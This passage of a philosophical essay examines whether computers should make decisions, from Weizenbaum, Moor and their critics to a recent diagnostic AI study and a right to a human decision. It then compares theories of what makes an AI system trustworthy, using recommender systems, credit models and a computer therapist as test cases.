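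Weizenbaum wrote that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. But people learn about the world by growing up as human beings, and a computer has to learn in some other way. He argued that its intelligence will therefore always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs, including judging and psychiatry. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum allows that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions there, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection concerns what computers ought to do, so evidence about what they can do would not answer it.

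Weizenbaum ends the same passage with a weaker claim, that because nobody now has a way to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That reason would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer, but the claim about alien bases still would. He also raised a more practical worry in a 1972 article, quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023). He wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it.

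These arguments rested on an attack on *instrumental reason*, thinking that looks for the best means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. Weizenbaum quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". According to Angus, Weizenbaum thought computers encouraged this habit because a program applies fixed rules to whatever data it receives and leaves out the situation the data came from. Once people treat the program as a model for all thought, they see every problem as a technical one. St George's treated choosing students as a technical problem when it tested only whether its program matched the panel.

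But an office of clerks following a manual could make the same mistake. The attack on instrumental reason is mainly a warning about unexamined purposes. It cannot by itself show that a machine is the wrong agent for a good purpose.

Angus objects instead that Weizenbaum explains what is wrong with calculation but not what judgement is. Weizenbaum stresses that people understand one another through shared context. Angus replies that people must also be able to step outside the contexts they inherit and criticise them. For example, a judge's close familiarity with a town's customs may make it harder to notice that one of them is unjust.

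### What the reviewers made of it

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. Buchanan was a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on some of the leading AI programs of the time.

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot put into language.
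3. Therefore, it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the first premise hard to apply, because people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous units, as when they vote. To reach his conclusion, Weizenbaum also needs the unstated premise that anyone who does not fully understand a person treats that person as less than whole. No human judge fully understands a defendant, so this premise would rule out human judges too. If Weizenbaum says instead that judges understand defendants well enough, a computer might one day do so too.

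Weizenbaum would do better to say that people share something other than a degree of understanding. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford geneticist Lederberg found this the most persuasive part of a book he otherwise criticised heavily. He agreed that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, or "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely, and undesirable, that machines would get that experience.

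Buchanan was also troubled by Weizenbaum's attitude to giving reasons. When some scientists called for a halt to certain experiments with DNA, Weizenbaum asked why they felt they had to explain themselves. Buchanan answered that the public cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons. Weizenbaum urged his colleagues to follow their consciences, but we don't know what another person's conscience tells them, so knowing that they have consulted it may not make us feel any safer. Buchanan seems right, particularly when a ban would deny other people a treatment they want.

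John McCarthy, of Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, pressed Weizenbaum on this case. They agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do. But McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people, and thought such proposals should be judged by their benefits and drawbacks once they became concrete. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient and the surgeon lose by it. He wrote that surgeons need some emotional distance to cut into a living body, but that nobody should lead a patient to see himself as a mere object. He feared that treatment by a computer would necessarily do that.

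This fear is partly a prediction about patients, so evidence could bear on it. Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were confused, or whether many found the exchange useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He compared the exchange to reading a book and asked whether anyone could show by experiment that it helped. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, the company's head of safety posted that she had had an emotional, personal conversation with it about stress. She is very unlikely to have mistaken it for a person, so the episode supports Lederberg's doubt that users were confused.

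Weizenbaum could reply that she is not the kind of patient he was worried about. He also expected the greatest harm to be to human culture, as people changed their idea of what a person is, and a clinical trial would not measure that.

### Moor asks for evidence

The philosopher James Moor thought that much of this argument went further than the evidence supported. He begins *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) by defending the idea that computers make decisions at all. Deciding in a narrow sense is selecting an option, as when someone picks a card, while deciding in a broad sense includes finding out what the options are and weighing them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did all of this. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the possible positions with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights with experience, until it beat a champion.

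Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people are able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to do so. Likewise, a computer can be able to make decisions that nobody has yet given it the power to make.

Moor treats whether a computer is competent at a task as an empirical question, and the right evidence depends on the task. Some decisions have *clear standards*, so each is plainly correct or incorrect. For example, if a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. Other decisions, such as a professor's grades, have *fuzzy standards*. Nobody can count how many of the grades are correct, so a critic has to examine the reasons for them. Many decisions lie between these extremes.

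His example of a computer working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, and a doctor could ask which of them had led to its advice. Because experts disagreed about the best treatment in some cases, MYCIN could not have a clear record of right and wrong answers. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable.

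Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture when he argued that their decisions rest on unacceptable bases. Moor replies that this comparison confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits. Similarly, a computer will never have a bacterial infection, but it may still be very good at making decisions about such infections.

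Moor also finds the word "bases" ambiguous. It could mean the justifications a computer offers, which might be outstanding and even include a superb theory of justice. It could also mean the computer's internal workings, which Moor thinks matter only as far as they reliably produce good decisions and, where relevant, good justifications. He concludes that Weizenbaum has not shown that either must "always and necessarily" be unacceptable.

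Moor is right that Weizenbaum has not shown this. But the test for fuzzy standards is harder to apply now than it was to MYCIN, whose explanations listed the rules it had used. A large language model can write an excellent justification that does not describe how it reached its answer. Human judges rationalise too, but when the justification is the main evidence of competence, it matters whether the next decision will rest on the same reasons.

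### Three rules that fail

People may have reasons to withhold the power to decide from even a competent computer. Moor considers three rules for withholding it, calls them "dubious maxims", and offers a counterexample to each.

| Computers should never make decisions that | Why this is plausible | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| people want to make | Choosing is a pleasure and a freedom, and nobody wants a computer to decide which shoe to put on first | A computer makes medical decisions so much better than people that it saves many lives |
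| people can make more competently | Nobody wants the less competent doctor | Some factory work or space travel is so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth a loss of competence |
| people cannot override | Science fiction is full of machines that take control | Computers drive cars far more safely than people, and accidents soar when people intervene |

Moor concludes that we should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and ask, in each situation, whether using a computer would promote our values better than leaving the decision to people.

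The counterexamples succeed against rules containing the word "never", but Moor's example about cars proves less than it may seem to. Even if passengers cannot override a car in traffic, a government may still be able to take all such cars off the road. The example is therefore consistent with a rule that someone must always be able to withdraw a system.

Moor's general method is also open to challenge because it compares consequences. A person who believes that defendants are owed a human judge may think they are owed one regardless of the consequences. Moor can count the wish for a human judge as one of our values and weigh it against others, but his opponent would reply that a court should not weigh it against other values.

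### The exception, and who sets the priorities

Moor does allow one absolute ban, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We judge every other decision by these basic goals, and by definition there are no further goals by which to judge a change to them. We want computers to work for our ends, so we should not let them decide, for instance, to promote computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. Moor thought the ban would exclude very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

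Priorities among goals come up far more often. Suppose a hospital has one place left on a nursing programme. The place would give Ann four more months of good health and save the hospital \$2,000. It would give Ben two more months and save \$9,000. If the hospital values a month of health at $v$ dollars, Ann should get the place when

$$4v + 2{,}000 > 2v + 9{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } v > 3{,}500.$$

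A model that ranks patients by predicted savings will choose Ben whatever $v$ is, which amounts to setting $v$ at zero. If its target variable is months of health instead, it will choose Ann and ignore the savings. Either way, the choice of target sets a priority between health and money.

Read literally, Moor's rule allows this, because a person chose the target. But that person may never have thought about $v$. The team at CarCorp changed which borrowers would reach a lender while discussing only costs and data. In cases like these nobody has set the priorities, and Moor's rule does not require anyone to, since it only bars computers from setting them.

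The exception would work better as a duty to state, before an organisation uses a system, which goals the system trades against each other and at what rate. Someone who can answer for the system should make that statement. Moor's closing remarks suggest something similar. He writes that computers are not morally or legally responsible for their decisions, so people must keep asking what a computer is competent to do, what evidence shows this, and why using it is better than using a person. He expected economic pressures to discourage them from asking.

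Stating priorities in advance may still be difficult. If Lindblom was right that officials discover what they value by choosing between actual policies, people who hand over those choices may lose their way of finding out what they value. A hospital committee that has argued over patients like Ann and Ben for years will probably have some idea of what $v$ should be, but one that has always accepted the model's ranking may have none, and would then struggle to tell whether the model's priorities were right.

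### When the computer is better

In 1979 Moor had to imagine a computer that was far better than people at medical decisions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of a system that comes close to his description in one task, diagnosis. *Science* published the study that October. The system, MAI-DxO, works step by step, using what Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

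| Share of diagnoses that were correct | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The Korean news report *"Better Than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026) gives the number of very hard cases as 304, so the system got about 252 of them right. Each case had an expected diagnosis to compare with the system's answer. In Moor's terms, these are fairly clear standards, and the system has the better record.

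His questions about competence also show the limits of the result. The system could name the disease in a simulated case, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Park adds that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, while the physicians in the comparison were generalists. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study real patients, which should provide better evidence.

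None of this refutes Weizenbaum, who had already granted that computers might reach correct decisions, so even a perfect score would not answer his objection. But it is doubtful that the objection applies to diagnosis, because working out which disease explains a set of symptoms and test results does not obviously require wisdom or shared human experience. Weizenbaum himself accepted, as Lederberg notes, that computers had helped scientists solve problems in chemistry and mathematics, where strong theories guided the work. His objection has more force when a doctor must tell a patient that she is dying, or help her decide whether another round of treatment is worth the suffering, and it could be inappropriate to give that decision to a system even if it is excellent at diagnosis.

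The more competent a computer is, the more patients can lose when a person does the task instead. When computers were no better than doctors, patients lost little by refusing them, so nobody needed a strong reason to refuse. If the gap in the study carried over to hospitals, generalists working alone would miss the correct diagnosis in 47 more of every 100 very hard cases than the machine would. Anyone who now wants a person to make the diagnosis needs a reason strong enough to justify those additional missed diagnoses.

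A natural compromise is for the machine to advise and the doctor to decide. Buchanan favoured something like this, and held that competent managers understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain willing to override it. The compromise works well as long as each catches the other's mistakes. But if the machine became so much better that most of the doctor's corrections made things worse, she would face the problem in Moor's example of the cars. She could defer to the machine nearly every time and no longer decide much, or keep overriding it and harm some of her patients.

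### A right to a human decision

Some legal scholars have looked for a defence of human judgement that does not weaken as machines improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson accept that machines will make fewer and fewer of the errors that people now catch. They argue from democratic equality that those who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves. A judge who sentences a thief could one day stand trial, and should pass sentence with that in mind. A computer does not meet this condition, however fair its sentences are, because it cannot go to prison.

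This strengthens Weizenbaum's objection, because it does not require the machine to misunderstand anyone. It also explains why sentencing seems different from diagnosis. A judge exercises the state's authority over a fellow citizen, while a doctor is trying to find out what is wrong. A computer's inability to fall ill is therefore not a problem for diagnosis, as Moor thought in the case of MYCIN.

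Roles are often reversible only in theory, which weakens the argument. A wealthy official who decides welfare claims will probably never make one. Many defendants might also prefer a more accurate decision to one made by an equal. The use of computer predictions in bail hearings already raises this choice.

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is more sceptical. Huq considers whether a right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, their claim to individual consideration, or the wider harms of machine decisions. He finds that none justifies a general right. In most cases he would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

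Huq's proposal is attractive where the alternative is a hurried official filling in a form, like the assessor who entered "no foot problems" for an amputee. It seems less adequate for criminal sentencing. A sentence partly expresses a community's condemnation of what one of its members has done, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that on the community's behalf. A narrower right to a human decision could cover such cases and leave diagnosis to the person or machine that does it best.

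Such a right would not give Weizenbaum everything he wanted, because people can usually waive their rights. A patient who preferred a computer therapist could still have one. Weizenbaum opposed computer therapy even for patients who wanted it, because he thought it would damage everyone's idea of what it means to be human.

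## Does "trustworthy" mean more than reliably doing what a system is for?

Suppose a company earns money for every minute a patient spends talking to its computer therapist. It has built the therapist to keep her talking, and the therapist does this very well. The therapist has functional trustworthiness because it reliably fulfils its function, but it lacks moralised trustworthiness because she would be wrong to trust it with her recovery. Philosophers disagree about which of these counts as trustworthiness, and some think that no machine today can be trustworthy in any sense.

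### Trust and reliance

We rely on seat belts to hold and on the heating to come on. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, adopt a definition of reliance as acting on the supposition that something will behave in a certain way. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate and describe trust as reliance plus some "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

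In an influential 1986 article, Annette Baier proposed that goodwill separates trust from reliance. When we trust a friend with a secret, we count on her to keep it because she cares about us. If she tells it, we feel betrayed, whereas a lift that breaks down can only disappoint us. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He is not trustworthy, even though they can rely on him to treat them well.

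Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness by commitments rather than goodwill. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, others may come to rely on the sandwiches. But he never committed to bringing any, so nobody is entitled to feel betrayed if he stops. On Hawley's view, trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid taking on any they cannot keep. Their motives don't matter, so even the frightened employer might count as trustworthy.

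Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. If trusting someone only means predicting that they will do what we expect, AI can qualify, but Ryan considers this only reliance. If trust requires goodwill, AI does not qualify because it does not care about anyone. If trust requires someone we can hold responsible, AI does not qualify either, because we cannot sensibly blame software. For similar reasons, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

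Ryan also worries about who takes the blame. When a self-driving car crashes because of its software, the manufacturer should answer for it, and calling the car itself trustworthy makes it easier for the manufacturer to avoid responsibility. Similarly, someone bidding on eBay can trust the company to deal with fraud, but can only rely on its website and algorithms.

### Obligations without a mind

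Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, drew the opposite lesson in 2023. We can judge whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without first finding out whether it has a will or a character. A theory that rules this out is probably too closely modelled on human beings.

They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive a machine's obligations from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning, although nobody blames it. An artefact's functions can come from two sources. A *design function* is what its designers intended it to do. An *etiological function* is one that a type of thing has acquired through past success. Past knives cut well, and this benefited the people who used them, which is partly why people still make knives. So a knife ought to cut, whatever its designer intended.

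Roughly, and leaving out some refinements, their definition is

$$x \text{ is trustworthy in context } c \iff d(x,\varphi) \ge t_c \text{ for every } \varphi \text{ in } \Phi_c(x).$$

Here $\Phi_c(x)$ is the set of $x$'s obligations that matter in context $c$, $d(x,\varphi)$ is the strength of $x$'s disposition to fulfil obligation $\varphi$, and $t_c$ is the strength required in that context. A doctor's patients and the hospital's managers may have different obligations in mind when they judge whether she is trustworthy, so they may reach different answers without contradicting each other.

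Simion and Kelp's main example is a system for detecting cancer. Suppose it fails to detect the simplest tumours, either because its designers made a mistake in their plans or because they included a line of code that makes it crash whenever it encounters one. In both cases the system works as designed. If its obligations came from its design alone, it would be as trustworthy as a system that finds the tumours. Simion and Kelp think Hawley's theory would have this result if we treated a machine's design as its commitments.

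Simion and Kelp's own theory avoids this problem. Cancer-detection systems continue to exist partly because they find tumours, so this one ought to find them too. When the function a system was designed for conflicts with the function that has a history of success, the latter takes priority. They argue that reliably doing the job comes first for anything that has a job, and that a design is only a plan for doing it. If engineers discover a more reliable way, later designs will usually adopt it.

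This rule makes the functional view stricter than it may seem. If tenant-screening software has survived because it finds households that pay, then the fictional landlord's model, which he bought to keep out large families, is bad at its job and therefore untrustworthy, even if it does exactly what he wanted. But this result depends on the software's history. If such software spread because it let landlords turn away people they disliked, then turning them away is part of its function, and his model meets the standard. He could also claim that his model belongs to a different type, just as a blunt knife is a poor knife but may be a good stage prop.

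Simion and Kelp see another advantage in their theory. Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy rarely explain why each item is included, and a system's function may provide the reason. A system that scores people's credit should be able to explain its scores, because rejected applicants need to know what to improve. A system that detects cancer may not need to explain its results to patients, most of whom could not follow the explanation.

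### Are these real obligations?

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, sides with Baier, arguing that nothing can be trustworthy without goodwill. Part of her argument is that trust, unlike reliance, leaves people open to betrayal, and she doubts that a machine could betray anyone.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) respond using Hawley's sandwich example. The colleagues in that example could predict that there would be sandwiches, but they could not say that there ought to be. We can say both about a machine such as a navigation device, because it is supposed to find the route. If betrayal means falling short of what others are entitled to expect, then machines can betray us. If it means more than that, trust does not require the possibility of betrayal, since people say that they trust their new car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. Kelp and Simion also mention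 the motto "In God we trust", because believers who think God is perfectly good trust him while seeing no risk of betrayal.

Durán and Pozzi think that talk of trusting cars is figurative, and point out that nobody demands an apology from a car. But this usage is so common that it is hard to tell where the literal meaning ends. Zanotti and colleagues observe that people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, so examples of everyday usage won't settle whether trust means more than reliance.

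Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, makes a more damaging objection. Imagine that a bioengineer who wants a navigator creates a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and that she has survived because she is good at it. Neither fact gives her an obligation to navigate. Choi asks why a navigation device in the same position would have one.

Kelp and Simion reply that things with functions are only obliged to fulfil them when they are working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device still in its box violates no obligation. This doesn't help with the engineered woman, who may be in normal conditions and still be free to take up gardening. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter 2023) offers a better reply. Carter accepts that a machine can have obligations because he takes them to be of a special kind that comes from functions, like a heart's obligation to pump. People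 have other kinds of obligation, and the woman's freedom concerns those.

On that reading, though, the theory requires less than the word "obligation" suggests. It still distinguishes trustworthiness from reliability, because a printer can reliably jam every Friday even though it is not supposed to jam. "Trustworthy" then means "reliable at what it is supposed to do", which leaves open who or what decides what a system is supposed to do.

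### Untrustworthy because it works

Carter's own objection starts from the fact that the cancer system, like a program that identifies faces, has a *representational* function, which is to describe the world accurately. Many AI systems have other functions. AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, writes useful computer programs. YouTube's recommender, as Carter describes it, serves to keep people watching so that they see more advertisements. It will suggest a video that is more likely to keep a viewer watching over one that better fits her interests. Carter cites research suggesting that this has led the recommender to promote conspiracy theories out of proportion to what people searched for.

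Carter thinks Simion and Kelp face a dilemma. If fulfilling any function counts towards trustworthiness, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which he finds unacceptable. If only representational functions count, the recommender no longer qualifies, but neither does AlphaCode, even though nothing seems to be wrong with it.

Limiting trustworthiness to representational functions would not exclude every bad purpose either. Software that identifies members of a persecuted minority in photographs represents the world accurately, and it can do more harm as its accuracy improves.

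The philosopher Rune Nyrup also uses recommender systems as a counterexample. They can encourage addictive habits, exploit anger and draw people towards extreme material. But they sell products and hold attention, which is what their designers want and a large part of why such systems survive. The function their designers intend matches the one that helps explain their survival, so the rule about which overrides the other cannot help.

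His other example is a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Lenders keep using such models because they are accurate overall, but a model can be accurate overall and still judge small groups poorly. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from a minority. One model judges 95 percent of majority applicants and 70 percent of minority applicants correctly, or 93.75 percent overall. A second model judges 93 percent and 88 percent correctly, or 92.75 percent overall. A lender who wants the fewest mistakes will choose the first model, although it misjudges 150 of the 500 minority applicants and the second would misjudge only 60.

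The credit example is weaker than the recommender example. Simion and Kelp could say that a credit model is supposed to judge each applicant correctly, and that an applicant from the minority is entitled to ask how well it judges people like her. Her context would then put a different task into $\Phi_c$, and the model would fail at it. Nyrup would probably reply that the model is kept in use because of its overall accuracy, so its function doesn't require it to be accurate about her. Simion and Kelp can't point to a similar task in the recommender's case, because the harm comes from doing the job well.

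Nyrup considers two ways Simion and Kelp could add avoiding harm to the recommender's functions. One is to treat it as a design function, since some designers do intend their systems to avoid polarising people. But suppose one company tries to reduce polarisation and reduces it only slightly, while another never tries. The second company's system would then absurdly be more trustworthy, because it fulfils all of its functions while the first company's system falls short of one.

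The other way is to argue that avoiding harm is part of the history of success, because people prefer to use systems that treat them well. Nyrup doubts this, since the public has only recently begun to worry about bias and polarisation. The argument would also make the theory circular, because whatever led people to trust a system would help to make it trustworthy. A system that survived by convincing its users that it was unbiased could count as more trustworthy for doing so, even if it was biased.

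Nyrup thinks the theory goes wrong because it starts from simple tools. The person who has to trust a knife is usually its user, and the knife's function serves that person's interests. An AI system may serve one person at another's expense. He sees no reason why people should trust a technology whose function is to exploit their trust.

### Taking obligations from a role

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations, but changes where the obligations come from. An AI system often takes over work that people used to do within a *social practice*, a shared way of doing things in which people can hold one another to account, such as medicine or lending. He proposes that the system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role in the practice, given how introducing the system changes that practice. In the formula, he changes only what goes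 into $\Phi_c(x)$.

His example is medical diagnosis, where patients need someone to explain the diagnosis so that they can consent to treatment and plan their lives. A system that cannot explain anything may still be trustworthy if a doctor who understands the case can explain the diagnosis. But if doctors depend on the system so much that they no longer understand their patients' cases, nobody can give the explanation, and the system acquires an obligation to provide it. So the same software's trustworthiness could vary from one hospital to another.

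The computer therapist clearly fails this test. A therapist ought to help patients recover, even if they then stop coming, so a system that takes over the role ought to do the same. The recommender is harder to judge because it is less clear whose role it has taken. If it has replaced an editor, perhaps it should take truth into account, but if it has replaced a shop assistant who suggests other things to buy, the norms are looser.

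Nyrup first suggests that the right norms are those that best allow a practice to achieve its social function. He then admits that this is not enough, because some practices partly serve unjust ends, such as exploiting people who are already badly off. If landlords in a town have long worked together to keep out a minority, the norms that best serve their practice are unjust. He would therefore like to add more substantial moral commitments, perhaps by counting something as a social practice only if it benefits everyone or lets people hold one another accountable in appropriate ways, but he leaves the details open.

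### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion accept much of what their critics say about the recommender. They say it is trustworthy at keeping people watching if it does so reliably, but not at preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because neither is one of its functions.

This concedes less than it appears to. The critics wanted to say that something is wrong with the recommender in particular, but a toaster also has no function of preventing conspiracy theories, so lacking that function doesn't make the recommender any worse than a toaster.

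Someone could still ask whether the system is trustworthy overall. Kelp and Simion reply that "George is trustworthy" differs from "George is a trustworthy babysitter" because only the second names a role, and they think "trustworthy AI" is like the second. They argue that someone can be trustworthy in a morally abhorrent role. If a crime boss orders a killing, a gang member who is disposed to carry it out swiftly is to that extent a trustworthy gang member, even though murder is much worse than spreading conspiracy theories. The standard for "trustworthy" comes from the noun it modifies, as Geach thought the standard for "good" did.

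The example works because it is clear who trusts the gang member. He is trustworthy to his boss, but that gives his victims no reason to trust him. Similarly, the recommender may be trustworthy to the company that runs it, but Nyrup was asking whether the viewers should trust it, and they are in a different position from the company.

"AI" also isn't a role like "babysitter" or "gang member". We know roughly what a babysitter has to do, but "AI" covers everything from chess programs to tumour detectors, so we can infer almost nothing from the label about what a trustworthy one would do. To apply the standard, we have to know what the particular system is supposed to be, which takes us back to the disagreement about functions and roles.

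Kelp and Simion themselves accept that moral norms apply to some roles. Choi had objected that their theory leaves out people who do more than duty requires. They answer with two nurseries that have the same record, except that one gives the children a sticker every week. They think the sticker is nice but doesn't make the nursery more trustworthy. If one nursery serves more fruit, however, they agree that it may be more trustworthy, because the moral and social norms that govern nurseries include giving children healthy food. So being a trustworthy nursery depends partly on morality, while being a trustworthy gang member does not. The answer for a recommender seems to depend on whether its role is more like a nursery's or a gang member's, and Nyrup's proposal at least offers a way to find out.

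They also argue that Nyrup's proposal doesn't solve the problem it was meant to address. If the recommender's social function is to suggest things people will watch, it can do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. And if a social practice has to benefit everyone involved, recommending videos in this way may not be one. Nyrup's theory would then give the recommender no obligations to violate. This is a fair criticism of a proposal that he only sketched. He could avoid it by saying that moral norms apply to what people do together, whether or not it qualifies as a social practice.

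### Do moral norms apply to bottling machines?

Kelp and Simion anticipate that answer and think it proves too much. Many artefacts take part in social practices, and many do work that people used to do, as machines do throughout manufacturing. If taking over a human role were enough to bring a system under moral norms, factory machines would be under them too, which Kelp and Simion find implausible.

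Nyrup can say that a bottling machine ought not to let broken glass into the bottles, partly because glass injures people, without implying that the machine has moral duties, which would sound odd. Kelp and Simion use "ought" in this way when they say that a heart ought to pump. They don't mean that the heart is to blame if it fails. A view that Durán and Pozzi attribute to the philosopher Philip Nickel would make this use of "ought" easier to accept. On his view, we can have expectations about how an AI system ought to behave, while its designers are the ones who have to meet them.

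Zanotti and colleagues argue that trust in AI and trust in people are different notions with a common core. Both require reliability and an ethical component, and both matter when people are vulnerable and uncertain about what will happen. For a person the ethical component may be goodwill, while for an AI system it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Metzinger's complaint does not apply here, because this account does not attribute motives to software.

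They don't extend this notion to lifts and thermostats. AI systems increasingly make or shape decisions that greatly affect people's lives, often without human guidance and in ways that people cannot inspect. They use software that detects skin cancer to show why reliability is not enough. In tests, such software has matched or beaten doctors, but some versions have done significantly worse on dark skin. The distinction between AI and other machines is a matter of degree, and a badly designed lift can kill people too. But the distinction answers the charge about factories reasonably well, because most factory machines do a fixed job that their operators understand.

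Kelp and Simion agree that moral norms govern how we *use* AI systems. If the recommender promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason to change it, use it with caution or perhaps not use it at all. But they insist that these norms have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

### Trusting the people around the machine

Song instead looks beyond the machine to the network it belongs to, which also includes its designers, the company that sells it, and legal and social institutions. She proposes that an AI is trustworthy when the technology is reliable and the people and organisations around it are trustworthy. This keeps Baier's requirement of goodwill but applies it to parties capable of goodwill. It also explains what is wrong with the computer therapist, whose company cares more about how long the patient uses it than about her recovery.

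Kelp and Simion reply that a network can be unjust even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and every machine is reliable. Systemic racism can work this way, and Song's theory implies that we should trust such a network. This is a good criticism, but it is surprising from them. If injustice is a reason not to trust a network whose parts all work well, a reader may wonder why they think it has no bearing on whether a recommender is trustworthy.

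Kelp and Simion could answer with a distinction they make elsewhere in the same article, between being trustworthy and being something that people should trust. If a joker spreads convincing evidence that an honest woman is a liar, she remains trustworthy, but anyone who has seen only that evidence ought not to trust her. So there can be good reasons not to trust something trustworthy, and Kelp and Simion could count injustice among them.

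Other writers have also used the idea of a network. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that the European Commission's framework for trustworthy AI relies mainly on technical and legal measures and misses much of the social complexity of systems that generate text and images. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, rework Song's theory using lexical thresholds. A threshold is lexical if nothing else counts until a system has met it. Lexical thresholds could answer the objection about unjust networks if one of them required that the network not treat people unjustly.

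### How much of this is about a word?

If both sides agree that the recommender is good at holding attention and that someone should change it, they may be disagreeing only about whether to call it "trustworthy". One way to find out is to have them restate their positions without that word and see whether they still disagree.

Much of the dispute disappears because Kelp, Simion and Nyrup can all accept that the recommender reliably fulfils its function and that people have moral reasons not to use it as it is. What Nyrup calls untrustworthiness is close to what Kelp and Simion would call a reason for viewers not to trust it. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, makes a similar point about policy debates. It argues that there is no agreed definition of "Trustworthy AI" because people with different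 worldviews understand trust differently. It calls trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups can use together while interpreting it differently.

Some disagreements remain under the ban. Ryan and Song would still say that we should direct attitudes such as resentment only at people, never at software. Nyrup would still say that a system with a harmful job is itself defective, so an engineer who makes it better at that job has not improved it. Kelp and Simion would say that the engineer has improved the system and made the world worse. This last disagreement could matter in practice if a company rewarded its engineers for making its products more trustworthy.

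The word "trustworthy" also matters because people act on it. Kelp and Simion want a theory that allows AI to be trustworthy partly because some systems detect certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who distrust them won't benefit from them. But this motive counts against their use of the word. Patients would take "trustworthy" as a reason to trust a system with their health. If the word applies equally to a recommender that harms its viewers, patients must also know what the system is for and whom it serves before the word gives them that reason.

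The functional view also has a practical advantage because, as Raji and colleagues noted, claims about performance are easier to test than claims about values. If an inspector calls a tenant-screening model untrustworthy in the moralised sense, the landlord doesn't know whether to repair the software or stop using it. With a functional verdict, he knows whether it works, but someone still has to ask whether its purpose is appropriate, and the danger is that nobody will.

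### What a certificate would tell people

Suppose an inspector certifies the recommender as "trustworthy AI". The inspector's theory of trustworthiness determines what viewers could learn from the certificate.

| Theory | What "trustworthy" requires | Could the recommender qualify? | What viewers could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan | A party with goodwill or moral responsibility | No, and neither could any other current AI | Nothing about the software, which can only be reliable |
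| Kelp and Simion | A strong disposition to do what its functions require | Yes, at keeping people watching | It does its job well, whatever the job is |
| Nyrup | Meeting the norms that should govern its role | Not while it exploits viewers | It does what something in its position ought to do |
| Song | Reliable technology, with trustworthy people and institutions around it | Only if the company means well by its viewers | The people behind it deserve trust |
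| Zanotti and colleagues | Reliability, and ethical design and use | Not if it undermines viewers' autonomy | It is reliable and respects certain values |

Most viewers would not know which row applied, and would probably assume the certificate meant the system was good for them. A company with a functional certificate could therefore benefit from a moralised reading without saying anything false. The people affected may not be users. A family applying for a flat does not choose to rely on the landlord's model, and a certificate that the model works does not assure them that it will treat them properly.

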